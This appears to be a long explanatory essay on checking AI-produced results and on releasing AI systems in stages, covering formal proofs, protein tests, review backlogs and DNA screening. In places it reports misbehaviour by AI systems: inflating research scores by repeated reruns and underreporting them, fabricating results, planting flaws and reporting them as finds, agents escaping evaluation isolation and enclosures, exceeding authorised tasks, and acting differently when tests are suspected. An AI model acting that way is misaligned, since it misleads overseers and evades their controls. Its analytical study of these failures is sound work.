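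*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes the kernel is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody has to read it. This is useful when a proof is very long. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with a grant lasting several years. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude then completed the whole project in eleven days and produced about 14 million lines of verified code. Reading that code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 486 days.

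There are a few ways to cheat in Lean, but a computer can look for them. A writer can type the word "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean will treat the gap as if it were filled. A writer can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. The command "#print axioms" lists everything a theorem assumes, directly or indirectly, including any "sorry". It lists only Lean's three standard axioms for the main results in *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper whose Lean code Claude helped to write.

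### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what people wanted it to. The 100-conjecture study warns that code can compile while proving something weaker than intended, or while assuming conditions that nothing can satisfy. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. The problem is easy to see here, but an impossible condition is much harder to notice among twenty technical assumptions. The usual precaution is to exhibit at least one object that meets all the assumptions. That can take a lot of work in advanced geometry, and *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) acknowledges that its partial formalisation contains no such example.

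The danger grows with the number of definitions a statement needs. Fermat's Last Theorem needs hardly any, because it concerns only sums of powers of whole numbers, and a reader can compare the formal version with the original in a minute. Results in many other fields need more. Lean's shared mathematical library, Mathlib, still lacks much of the vocabulary of modern geometry, so people or models formalising a result there have to write the missing definitions themselves and can get them subtly wrong. Reviewing these translations is becoming a research subject of its own, with benchmarks such as *LeanReviewBench* (2026).

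A second mismatch can arise between the formal proof and the written one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, together with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the two and found that the Lean code often assumes more than the paper does about the derivatives of various functions. One lemma is weaker in the code than in the paper because the extra assumptions make it cover fewer cases.

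This doesn't undermine the solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. But Lean checked only the code, so a mathematician who builds on a lemma from the paper may be relying on something that Lean didn't verify. Lean has no tool for showing that a paper and a piece of code contain the same argument.

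### The committee of five

Both problems came up again with the quantum Yang–Mills proof. Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations that physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, among other things. Solving the Millennium Prize problem requires proving that the quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (*existence*) and that it predicts no massless particles (the *mass gap*). OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that a model had proved existence. According to the announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model had written its proof by 9 September, and the Lean version was complete on 16 October, more than five weeks later.

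OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to assemble a group of outside experts. Троицкий вариант's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names the other four as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They had a written proof of 1,147 pages and about a million lines of Lean. On 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

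This was a sensible division of labour. The kernel had already checked the logic more reliably than five people could in two weeks, so they only had to do the one part a computer could not. That part was also hard. *Calabi-Yau at 50* jokes that in Lean's physics library the definition of a quantum field theory is still a "sorry", the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof or definition.

Peter Woit of Columbia University, the sharpest critic of the result, objects to this part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. A compactness argument takes a series of approximations and shows that some of them must close in on a limit, but it reveals little about that limit. (An endless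 list of numbers between 0 and 1 must bunch up somewhere, but knowing this doesn't tell you where.) Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. He also objects to the announcement's phrase "completion of the Standard Model", since the theory in question has no Higgs field.

The dispute is about whether this is the theorem the problem asked for, so the theorem holds whoever is right. The committee judged that it was, and one of its members, Jaffe, had helped to write the problem. That is a good reason to accept its judgement on pure Yang–Mills theory, although the sentence Woit quotes is hard to dismiss. On the Standard Model, Woit's complaint seems right, and it is a reason to be careful with headlines. Lean certifies a formal statement, so somebody has to check each paraphrase between that statement and the press release.

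The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, the problem's other author, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have solved the problem by the 1990s. Judging how much credit earlier work deserves takes a reader who knows the literature. A formal check can't help with this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the ideas.

The committee at first published only the code and withheld the written proof. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, another of Woit's posts, describes how the committee came to release the proof after much controversy. By then, outsiders had used AI agents to turn the code into their own explanations, starting within hours of when the code came out.

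People still lose something when they accept a theorem they can't follow. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes formalising to illuminate an argument from formalising just to have code that verifies the final statement, and expresses the hope that mathematicians will prefer the former. A practical reason to agree is that Williams and Zamir found the unannounced circuit bound in OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper because they were reading it, and a certificate for the main theorem would not have shown them the bound.

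### Testing proteins in the laboratory

A proof in Lean can't show that one protein will stick to another, so someone has to make the protein and test it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes such tests, carried out with a laboratory partner, Onava. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the spot on each where a small new protein should attach, and wrote code to generate suitable shapes. A specialised model then proposed the chain of amino acids for each shape, and others helped choose which candidates to make.

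Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The hits were spread very unevenly. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports 18 on an immune-system protein, IL-17A, and only one on a protein called TrkA. It also says OpenAI admitted that RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a higher hit rate in its original study. Such rates are hard to compare because they depend on how strictly researchers filter candidates before testing and what they count as binding.

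A process that fails nine times out of ten would be useless for building bridges, but it's fine here. Suppose that each candidate works with probability $p$, that a working one is worth $V$, that a test costs $c$, and that a failure does harm $h$ on top of the cost of the test. Testing another candidate is worthwhile when

$$pV > c + (1-p)h.$$

With $p = 0.109$, this means $V$ must be greater than about $9.2c + 8.2h$, so a hit has to be worth more than about nine tests plus the damage from eight failures. A protein that fails to bind in a dish harms nobody, so $h$ is practically zero, and a promising starting point for a drug is worth far more than nine laboratory tests. If the candidates were instead untried medicines going straight into patients, $h$ would far outweigh the other terms and the same hit rate would be indefensible.

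Cheap tests also make luck matter less, because researchers can run more of them. If candidates succeed independently at the average rate, testing 40 gives a 99% chance of at least one hit. The chance is much lower for a target as difficult as TrkA. If Onava divided its candidates about evenly between the targets, only one in 64 worked on TrkA, and 40 tests would have had slightly less than an even chance of finding a hit.

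A low hit rate makes false alarms more important. If the test wrongly signalled binding for 2% of the proteins that don't bind, about six of the 35 hits would be false. The remedy is to retest the hits by a different method, which takes little work because there are only 35.

UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, mentions scientists who suspect that such models partly reproduce their training data instead of having learned how proteins work. OpenAI responds that its model proposed two sequences for one previously unseen shape, which differed from each other in 44 positions and both showed signs of binding. This question matters for predicting how the model will do on unfamiliar targets, but not for checking the 35 proteins, which bind either way.

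### Research without a quick test

Checking is hardest when the result is research whose value depends on many choices made during the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method. The target was the improvement achieved by SDPO, a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model tested had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

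On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported more than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good scores. Scores vary randomly between runs, so this raises the reported score even if the method is useless: the best of ten runs will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the true mean. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training).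 Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described at length the supposedly new mechanism, which did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work it came from.

As Owen and Bye point out, the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer with only the paper could have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. To notice the problem, she would have needed the complete log of training runs, to count how many lay behind each reported score. She would then have had to train with both the new method and the old one several times from fresh random starting points, giving each the same time, and compare the averages. She would also have had to remove the new mechanism and train again to find out whether it contributed anything, and compare it with earlier methods to judge its novelty, preferably with access to the model's own reasoning.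 Much of this means repeating the research, so checking loses most of its advantage over inventing.

A separate experiment gives an idea of how much human effort checking can take. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them, then asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. They knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, which are not close to the threshold for acceptance. One reviewer complained of prose so dense and hedged that it often hid what the agent had done. The team spent more than 100 hours with the agents' logs working out what had gone wrong.

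AI could also help with the reviewing. In that experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, so they would be useful for listing possible faults. They were worse at reaching a verdict, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright, and the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. A company that lets its agents choose their own reviewer should expect them to favor lenient ones too.

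Undetected cheating also makes measurements of the models themselves unreliable. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model had sometimes fabricated research results. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and considered neither figure robust.

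### More results than reviewers

A good check is useful only if someone has time to carry it out. Suppose 100 results arrive every week and reviewers can check 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 2,080 after a year. If reviewers take results in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of the year will wait about 35 weeks. This delay builds up without any sudden change or any drop in the reviewers' care.

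With AI, the number of results arriving for review also grows. If it starts at 100 a week and doubles every two years, while reviewers can still check only 60 a week, the backlog after one year is about 3,100. Hiring a fixed number of extra reviewers only postpones the problem. Checking capacity has to grow as fast as production capacity, or something has to restrict what enters the queue.

AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000, according to figures that Jedlička cites. At that rate the number doubles in about three years. One way to limit the queue would be to cap how many papers each person may submit. If the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, allowed each submitter two papers a month, this would restrain the most prolific submitters. But the total could keep rising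 as more people each sent one or two papers.

arXiv's moderators mainly decide whether a paper is suitable to post, which is much quicker than deciding whether it is correct. Reviewers who have to judge correctness are in a worse position, and the mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London in October complained that AI companies were flooding their field with papers almost impenetrable to human minds. Inside those companies, a shortage of reviewers contributes to the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

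Making the producer do more of the checking is a better approach than a cap. A journal could require a Lean proof with every AI-generated theorem, so that reviewers only had to examine the statement and the definitions. For experiments, it could require the full log of runs and the code to repeat them. If an automatic screen correctly rejected 45 of the 100 weekly results, reviewers who can check 60 a week could handle the remaining 55. This approach works well in mathematics and in programming tasks with thorough tests. It helps least with open-ended research, where reviewers need the most time and the screens are weakest.

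### Correct but not necessarily safe

All these checks establish whether a result does what its producer says it does, not whether anyone should use or publish it. A successful check can make a result more dangerous. If a model found a fast way to break a common encryption system, Lean could certify the method, and attackers would then know it was worth their time to implement. The toxic molecules that a drug-discovery model proposed in 2022 were only predictions, and laboratory tests would have narrowed them to the ones that would work as weapons.

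Even when the purpose is harmless, the property somebody has checked is rarely the only one that matters. Thanh Niên's *GPT-6 của OpenAI tiến vào lĩnh vực thiết kế protein* notes that binding is just the first step towards a drug. Researchers still have to find out whether the proteins are stable, active and safe, and whether they help patients. Those tests are slower and more expensive than checking binding, and failures can harm people once the tests involve them.

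## Testing and releasing AI systems in stages

A few dozen volunteers take a new medicine first, then hundreds of patients, then thousands, and after each step somebody decides whether to go on. Developers of frontier models increasingly use a similar process called *staged deployment*, in which they give a system to successively larger groups of users and decide at each step whether to continue, change something or stop. This tests the AI system instead of its inventions, so it can help even when the system produces far more results than people can check one by one.

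### The five steps

Developers sometimes skip or merge steps, and they seldom say in advance what would make them stop. The last column of the table below therefore gives sensible reasons for stopping, which are not always the ones developers use.

| Step | What the developer learns | What it can still undo | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Abilities and behaviour on prepared tasks | Nearly everything, if the test environment is sealed | A dangerous ability with no safeguard, or serious misbehaviour |
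| Internal use | Behaviour in long, real work on the company's own computers | Access, and most damage to its own systems | An incident whose cause staff have not found and fixed |
| Selected outsiders | What specialists can do with the model | Access, with a list of everyone who had it | A harmful ability that defenders are not ready for |
| Limited public release | How strangers try to misuse it, and uses nobody expected | Access, but not what users have built or published | Safeguards that people can bypass cheaply |
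| General release | Rare failures and effects on society | Access, as long as the developer runs the model itself | Unexplained rare harms should stop it from publishing the model |

How much of a release a developer can undo depends mostly on where the model runs. If the developer keeps the model's *weights* (the numbers adjusted during training) on its own computers, users only send requests and receive replies, and the developer can switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it indefinitely.

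Even the first step carries risk, because agents act while people test them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an evaluation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks to complete in isolation from one another, and that the agents got around this. Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and restarted one large training run only on 28 August, under new security requirements. It also put its next model, GPT-6 Astra, through an *alignment* evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend. OpenAI calls this evaluation "blocking", meaning staff could not start using the model until it passed.

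### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 the company described the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing GPT-2's text was and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

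The delay showed that a developer can learn something useful between stages. In a Cornell University study, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for text from the next-largest model. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little to the risk of deception.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 also showed that when one developer delays releasing a model, others can publish a copy first. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own full-sized copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

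GPT-2's staged release doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm, because there is no comparison case. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, in which case an immediate release would have been just as harmless, or the warning may have given other people time to prepare. The release also didn't test whether OpenAI would really stop the rollout, since nothing the company learned along the way gave it much reason to.

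### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, describes the early stages of its release in unusual detail. The model did so well during training that the company, for the first time, paused for 24 hours to review its alignment before letting staff use it widely. A team ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. In one, it replayed a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents and watched how the new model responded. The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

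Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead it gave roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software access for defensive security work only. The company's written safety policy did not require this restriction, so the decision was a matter of judgement. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first group had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

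The 24-hour review had missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. When asked to find flaws in a program, some of these versions occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as discoveries, though only in an isolated test environment. The company admits that when it first let staff use the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed.

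It gives several reasons for the miss. The automated tests could not easily reproduce the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. The small group of testers gave the model a limited variety of work, and a one-day deadline encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures. The limited variety is inherent in staging, because keeping the group small to limit the damage also limits what anyone can discover.

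Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but rated the overall risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models. Both judgements can be right. Suppose a new model takes reckless actions half as often as the old one, but each does five times as much damage because the model is more capable. The expected damage is two and a half times as large. A developer that looks only at the rate of misbehaviour would move to the next stage when it should stop.

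### One model, two levels of access

Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that watch for potentially dangerous requests. When they detected one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity blocks, and only the existing partners could use it.

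This arrangement divides a release by topic and by user as well as by time. Most people got nearly the whole model in June, since the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But people such as biologists lost the new model's help with most of their harmless questions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with the later Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of wider access since October.

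Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first. In October 2026, while only they had access, the model ranked first on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Rivals and the public therefore knew how capable it was before they could use it, which gives defenders time to prepare but also gives competitors a level of performance to aim for.

A US government order soon led Anthropic to reverse the public release. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off all users. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script greeted the model about once a minute, recorded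 the first failure at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

Deciding whether to restore access to Fable 5 was harder. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to reduce the danger. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details that would support a different one. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

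Nobody had agreed beforehand on what would justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each *jailbreak*, or way around the safeguards, by how much it adds to what a user could already do with existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A developer could decide in advance what score would make it stop or reverse a release, so that it wouldn't have to argue about the standard during an emergency.

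### A model that OpenAI did not release

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. But in a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

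The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. A developer that had expected each version to improve on the last might have skipped the tests that revealed these problems, so each new version has to start again from the first step.

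Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, which may explain the change. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. Training a model to overcome obstacles could plausibly teach it to overcome those that people set on purpose. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Canceling the launch delayed the series only by weeks, but OpenAI did so based on test results, before any customer had been harmed.

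### How many uses it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose that each use of a system has probability $p$ of causing some harm, independently of all the others. The chance of getting through $n$ uses without seeing the harm is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If a harm occurs once in a million uses, a trial of 100,000 uses has $np = 0.1$, so the chance of seeing at least one case is $P = 1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the developer needs $e^{-np} = 0.05$, which means $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$, or about 3 million uses.

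By the same arithmetic, a developer that finds no instance of a harm in $n$ uses can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/n$. OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks could at best have shown that some behaviour occurs less than once in 18,000 tasks. At a rate just under that limit, a service that handles a billion requests a day would still produce about 55,000 cases daily.

Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the responses that earlier versions of Mythos Preview gave during internal use, or fewer than one in 500,000. At that rate, testers would need at least 1.5 million ordinary responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case. A small group with 24 hours was unlikely to see one unless its tests happened to target the behaviour directly.

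Releasing a system in stages can't guarantee that a rare harm appears early, but it limits how often the harm happens before somebody can respond. If a harm has probability $p$ per use, the expected number of cases in $n$ uses is $np$. For a one-in-a-million harm, a stage of 3 million uses would produce about three cases, while going straight to a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 on the first day.

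This assumes somebody notices the harm. If monitoring catches only half of the cases, the developer needs 6 million uses for the same 95% chance, and it should expect six cases among them. Assuming that cases are independent also underestimates the risk when people misuse a model deliberately. An attacker who finds a request that works will repeat it and may share it, so one case can quickly lead to thousands.

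### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer that can't run millions of tests can try to learn more from each one. An ordinary test records only whether a reply was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful reply, even if it never did so during the test. They call this the request's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they could calculate it directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They could therefore detect a one-in-a-million chance of getting that sentence without sending the request a million times.

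Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among $n$ requests. Jones and colleagues argue from the statistics of extreme events that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = K n^{-d},$$

where $K$ and $d$ are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous requests in the test and then extend the curve.

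Suppose that the worst request among 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst among 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore produce a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts, although a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced none.

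One test of the method used 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of settings, including some with only 100 test requests, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the worst. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give a developer false confidence.

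Forecasts in the wider set were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself stayed below 0.02, but tiny probabilities matter when a system receives billions of requests.

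In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues let the model write full replies and checked whether each contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. The method again beat the simpler one, though a model's answers to such questions may differ from its behavior in real work.

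All these tests drew the trial requests and the later requests from the same source, but real attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses. The largest extrapolation was also only a thousandfold, far less than the jump from a test to a public service. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extrapolates even less far. It splits 7,725 requests into 30% for testing and 70% to represent deployment, so the second group is little more than twice the size of the first. Its method reduces the work needed to estimate the risk of each request, which would help with larger tests, but it does not solve the problem of changing requests.

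In both cases the researchers have to name the behaviour before they can measure it. They can forecast how often a model will explain how to make a known poison, but they can't use the method to forecast a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

### Abilities that tests miss

A test measures what testers get a model to do, and the model may be able to do much more. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*. Anthropic ran its biology tests on a version of Mythos Preview that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, gave it search and research tools, and rewrote its instructions after studying failures. Elicitation helps only with abilities that somebody thinks to test, which is why ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ability to reproduce the unit distance result went unnoticed.

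People also build new tools around a model after its release. A team of agents redid the unit distance proof, and testing one model alone would have revealed little about what that team could achieve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a single model directing more than a thousand others. A developer can allow for such additions by stopping somewhat below the level of ability it considers dangerous and repeating its tests when important new tools appear.

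A different problem is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do this without any understanding. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs in about 29% of its main test transcripts that the model was considering whether it was in a test, usually without writing this down. If such a model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and its suspicion were spread evenly over the transcripts, the tests would show 71% of the true rate of misbehaviour, which is a tolerable error. If it suspected a test in 90% of transcripts instead, they would show only 10% of the true rate. The error could be larger if suspicion were concentrated in the most dangerous scenarios, which tend to look the most artificial.

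Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes an otherwise excellent result harder to interpret. In more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened enclosure, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement may come partly from better behaviour and partly from better recognition of tests, and these figures don't separate the two.

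Researchers can partly work around a model's ability to recognise tests. They can replay real work, which looks less like a test because it was not written as one. They can also alter the model's internal activity to suppress the idea that it is being tested, then see whether its behaviour gets worse, as Anthropic did during the 24-hour review. And they can keep monitoring after release, when there is no test to recognise.

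### Recall, rivals and internal use

Releasing a system in stages depends on being able to reverse a step, but some steps are irreversible. Nobody can recall GPT-2's published weights, or an attack method that a partner found using a hosted model and then published. It is therefore sensible to take irreversible steps last. A developer can host a model for months, watch for rare failures, and only then consider publishing the weights. It can also ask partners to hold back dangerous results. Withholding the weights gives up some benefits, since outside researchers can study and modify a model more freely when they have them.

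Competition limits how long these measures can last. An estimate from May 2026 put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview would have been due by early August, whatever Anthropic decided. Four months can still be valuable to defenders, but only if they use the time to repair software. The lag is also an average over many abilities, and rivals may take longer to match a specialised one. Restricting access may lengthen the lag slightly, because competitors can train their own models on a public model's answers. Anthropic's classifiers also look for attempts to do this.

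The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders don't see some of the steps. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. During that time, the model could have damaged the company's systems or contributed to the next model. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic already had a more capable internal model when it released Mythos 5.2. However, METR, an outside tester, had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the public version.

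Developers can review a model before using it internally, as Anthropic and OpenAI began doing in 2026. But the people who decide whether a model has passed also want to use it, and Anthropic's first such review missed the worst behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to report how they decide to widen internal use, how they oversee the models used internally, and what incidents occur. An outside test just before public release comes too late for a model that helps with AI research, because by then the model may have spent weeks working on its successor.

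## Guarding the steps between a design and its use

Staged deployment controls who can use an AI system, but the system's inventions must still pass through further steps before they can hurt anyone. A protein design is only a string of letters until somebody makes the protein, and a method of breaking into a program stops working once somebody repairs the flaw. Even without foreseeing the next design, people can guard these steps by monitoring the materials and services that dangerous designs need and by repairing the systems that potential victims rely on.

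### Screening orders for DNA

Cells build proteins from instructions in DNA, so a laboratory that wants a new protein usually orders the DNA for it from a company. Before making the DNA, the company can use software to compare the order with sequences from known toxins and dangerous microbes. If there is a close match, staff investigate the order and the customer. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" for AI-assisted protein design, because a digital design has to become a physical molecule at that step.

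The check looks for resemblance to something already known, but AI tools can redesign a known protein so that its sequence looks quite different. The same team tested how much this matters in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on computers, and thousands got past the screening, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test and repair the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the study. In a second trial, GlobalSpec reports, the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The 3% they missed is not the rate at which working weapons would get through, because nobody knows how many of the variants would be harmful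 as real proteins.

A filter that misses 3% can still protect against repeated attempts because a flagged order draws attention to the customer. Someone with a dangerous design is therefore much more likely to be exposed than to receive the DNA. This works best if all companies screen and tell one another about suspicious orders. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, and a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise it. Such rules cover publicly funded laboratories but not private buyers, who would be covered only if sellers were required to screen.

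Screening that catches more dangerous sequences also tends to flag more harmless ones. If it flags 1% of 100,000 harmless orders, staff have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

The team fixed the screening without knowing which of the 75,000 variants anyone might order, but they knew which proteins the variants came from. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls predicting future synthetic proteins of concern a significant challenge. A toxin that worked in a new way and resembled nothing on the list could still get through. Screening therefore depends on predicting which kinds of protein will be dangerous, which is easier than predicting specific designs but can still go wrong. It also covers only what people make from DNA, so chemical suppliers would need similar checks for the toxic molecules that a drug-discovery model proposed in 2022.

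### Why faster design can favour the attacker

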